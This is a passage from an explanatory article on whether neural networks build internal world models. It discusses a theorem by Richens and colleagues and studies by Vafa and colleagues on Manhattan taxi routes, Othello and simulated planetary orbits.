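A realist will ask for a vehicle, meaning an internal state that carries the representation, and the theorem does not identify one. It does strengthen the argument that no real system could work from a complete table, since Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. By contrast, a system could use a single number for the door to answer every bet about it. An inner model is therefore a likely explanation of very general competence, but the theorem does not prove that one exists, and a large collection of local rules might also be compact enough.

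### How far the result resembles a triviality theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task maps onto almost any network that solves it, which looks like bad news for researchers. Geiger and colleagues remark that such results have a "strikingly similar flavor" to theorems that researchers present as good news, in which successful behaviour guarantees a matching inner structure. Their examples include a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby and a result by Richens and Everitt.

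According to Richens and colleagues, the Conant–Ashby theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible always responds to a given state in the same way. People often cite the theorem as proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But a device that did the same thing in every state would also respond to each state consistently, without modelling anything.

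The 2025 theorem, like Sutter and colleagues', starts from a system that succeeds at its task and proves that a mapping exists, without identifying any part of the system that does any representing. The recovery procedure gives the same result for any two mechanisms that make the same choices, however different they are inside.

The recovery procedure is less flexible than Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps, which can match one network to many different algorithms, so that a match does not favour any of them. The procedure is the same for every agent, and its only input is the agent's choices. If the door opened on 20% of pushes, a competent robot would switch at 2 and the procedure would return 0.15. An observer could not get the number from a cup of cooling coffee, because the coffee doesn't pursue goals. The theorem is therefore informative about what an agent's choices reveal, but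 nearly trivial as an account of how the agent makes them.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Few real systems have been shown to be as competent as the theorem requires. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined networks that seemed able to navigate Manhattan. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed, and a third from random drives.

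The usual test is whether the network's most probable next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this test is weak, using a variant of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Two tests therefore compare whole continuations. *Compression* compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The street map allows the same continuations after both, so the network should too. *Distinction* compares two routes that lead to different situations, so some continuations are possible after only one of them. Distinction *recall* is the share of these differences that the network reproduces, and distinction *precision* is the share of the network's differences that are real. The network counts as allowing a continuation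 if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

The observer in the opening example used this method to draw a diagram from the table robot's rows, grouping histories that had the same continuations. A complete table of legal routes would get perfect scores, so the measures test whether a coherent map can be recovered from the network's behaviour, not whether the network contains one.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Linear probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
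|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random drives | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network that learned from the shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The network that learned from random drives produced valid routes almost every time, even with half its turns replaced.

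Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes this last network produced. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they took routes from the real map, introduced random errors at the network's error rate and drew a map from those. This map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

Some of the low scores may reflect what the networks were trained to do. A network trained only on shortest routes should give legal but slower turns a low probability, although the measures count this as an error. When street lengths vary from trip to trip, the turns so far are evidence about which streets are slow today, so a good predictor should make different predictions after two different routes to the same corner. The network with a compression score of only 0.50 also handled detours very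 well. These points don't explain why the other two networks so often failed to reach the destination after one or two unexpected turns, when a driver with a map would look for another way.

Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. A network trained on championship games of Othello did poorly on both measures and failed as soon as they forced it to make unusual moves, while one trained on random games did well. They also tested language models from 2023 and 2024, which newer models have since surpassed. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged further clues differently depending on which set it had been given.

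### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask how a network uses what it has already learned when it learns something new. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths from geometric patterns, and Isaac Newton later found laws that explained those paths and also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (*R*² above 0.9999).

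They then trained the network further on small sets of new examples in which the right answer depended only on the true state of the system, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network had organised its knowledge around that state, it should have generalised from the examples by giving similar answers for similar states. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

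In a further test, the network had to learn the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for the formula that best fits the network's answers. It found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true state as input recovered Newton's law every time.

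The comparison is not entirely fair. A light planet's path around its sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network's input contained very little information about that mass, which the comparison model received directly. Predicting these orbits also doesn't require forces, since Kepler predicted planetary orbits without them. But neither point explains why the network's answers failed to follow distance, which can be calculated from the positions in its input.

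In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole Othello board. The board was often wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal. On new tasks, networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues write that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to calculate those moves.

### What a failure shows

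A system that fails such a test may have no model, a partial one, or one that it uses only for some tasks. If the map robot cannot find the archive, it may have only ever followed tape, its grid may be accurate except for the corridor that leads to the archive, or the grid may be complete but the routine for this errand never reads it.

The pattern of failures can help distinguish a partial map from stored routes. If the robot has a partial map, its trips should fail when they involve the missing corridor and succeed otherwise. The Manhattan network that learned from the shortest routes instead broke down after small departures from its usual kind of route, which suggests it had stored patterns of driving rather than a street map with gaps. A probe could still identify the current intersection 91% of the time, so the network carried information about its location that it did not use to recover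 from a detour.

The Othello boards with harmless mistakes look more like a partial model, since they lack what training did not reward. The editing experiments showed that a network can use its board state to choose moves, but the later tests suggest that networks do not readily build on the board when they learn a new task. Both can be true if a network's model is available to one process and not to others. Researchers cannot distinguish such a network from one with no model by its behaviour on the new task, so they would have to look inside the network.

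An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to its model of the world. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know its environment well but plan badly, in which case their procedure may miss knowledge that a probe would find.

### New goals, changed environments and systematic errors

Success at *new goals* is evidence for a model because stored responses to old goals are of little use for new ones. The map robot can plan a trip from the library to the print room even if it has only delivered post from the mailroom. The evidence is stronger the newer the goal is. A network trained on an enormous range of tasks may have been trained on a similar one, and outsiders often cannot check whether it was.

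*Changed environments* are a harder test. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. According to the 2025 paper, this takes more knowledge than achieving new goals. Suppose a lamp beside the fire door is always on when the door is unlocked. The robot can plan its trips using only the correlation between the two. If an electrician disconnects the lamp, the robot also needs the information that the lamp does not control the lock. But the table robot could pass this test too if its builders had anticipated every change.

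*Systematic errors* may be the most revealing, because a single false entry in a model affects many choices. If the map robot wrongly stores 0.2 for the fire door, it will choose the wrong bet for every *k* from 2 to 6 and take needless detours around the door. All these errors fit one false belief, whereas a misprint in the table robot's table affects only the choice in that row. An observer who has seen a few of the map robot's errors can therefore predict others, including errors on goals it has never had. If the robot then learns the door's true rate from experience and all the errors disappear together, stored responses become a much less plausible explanation.
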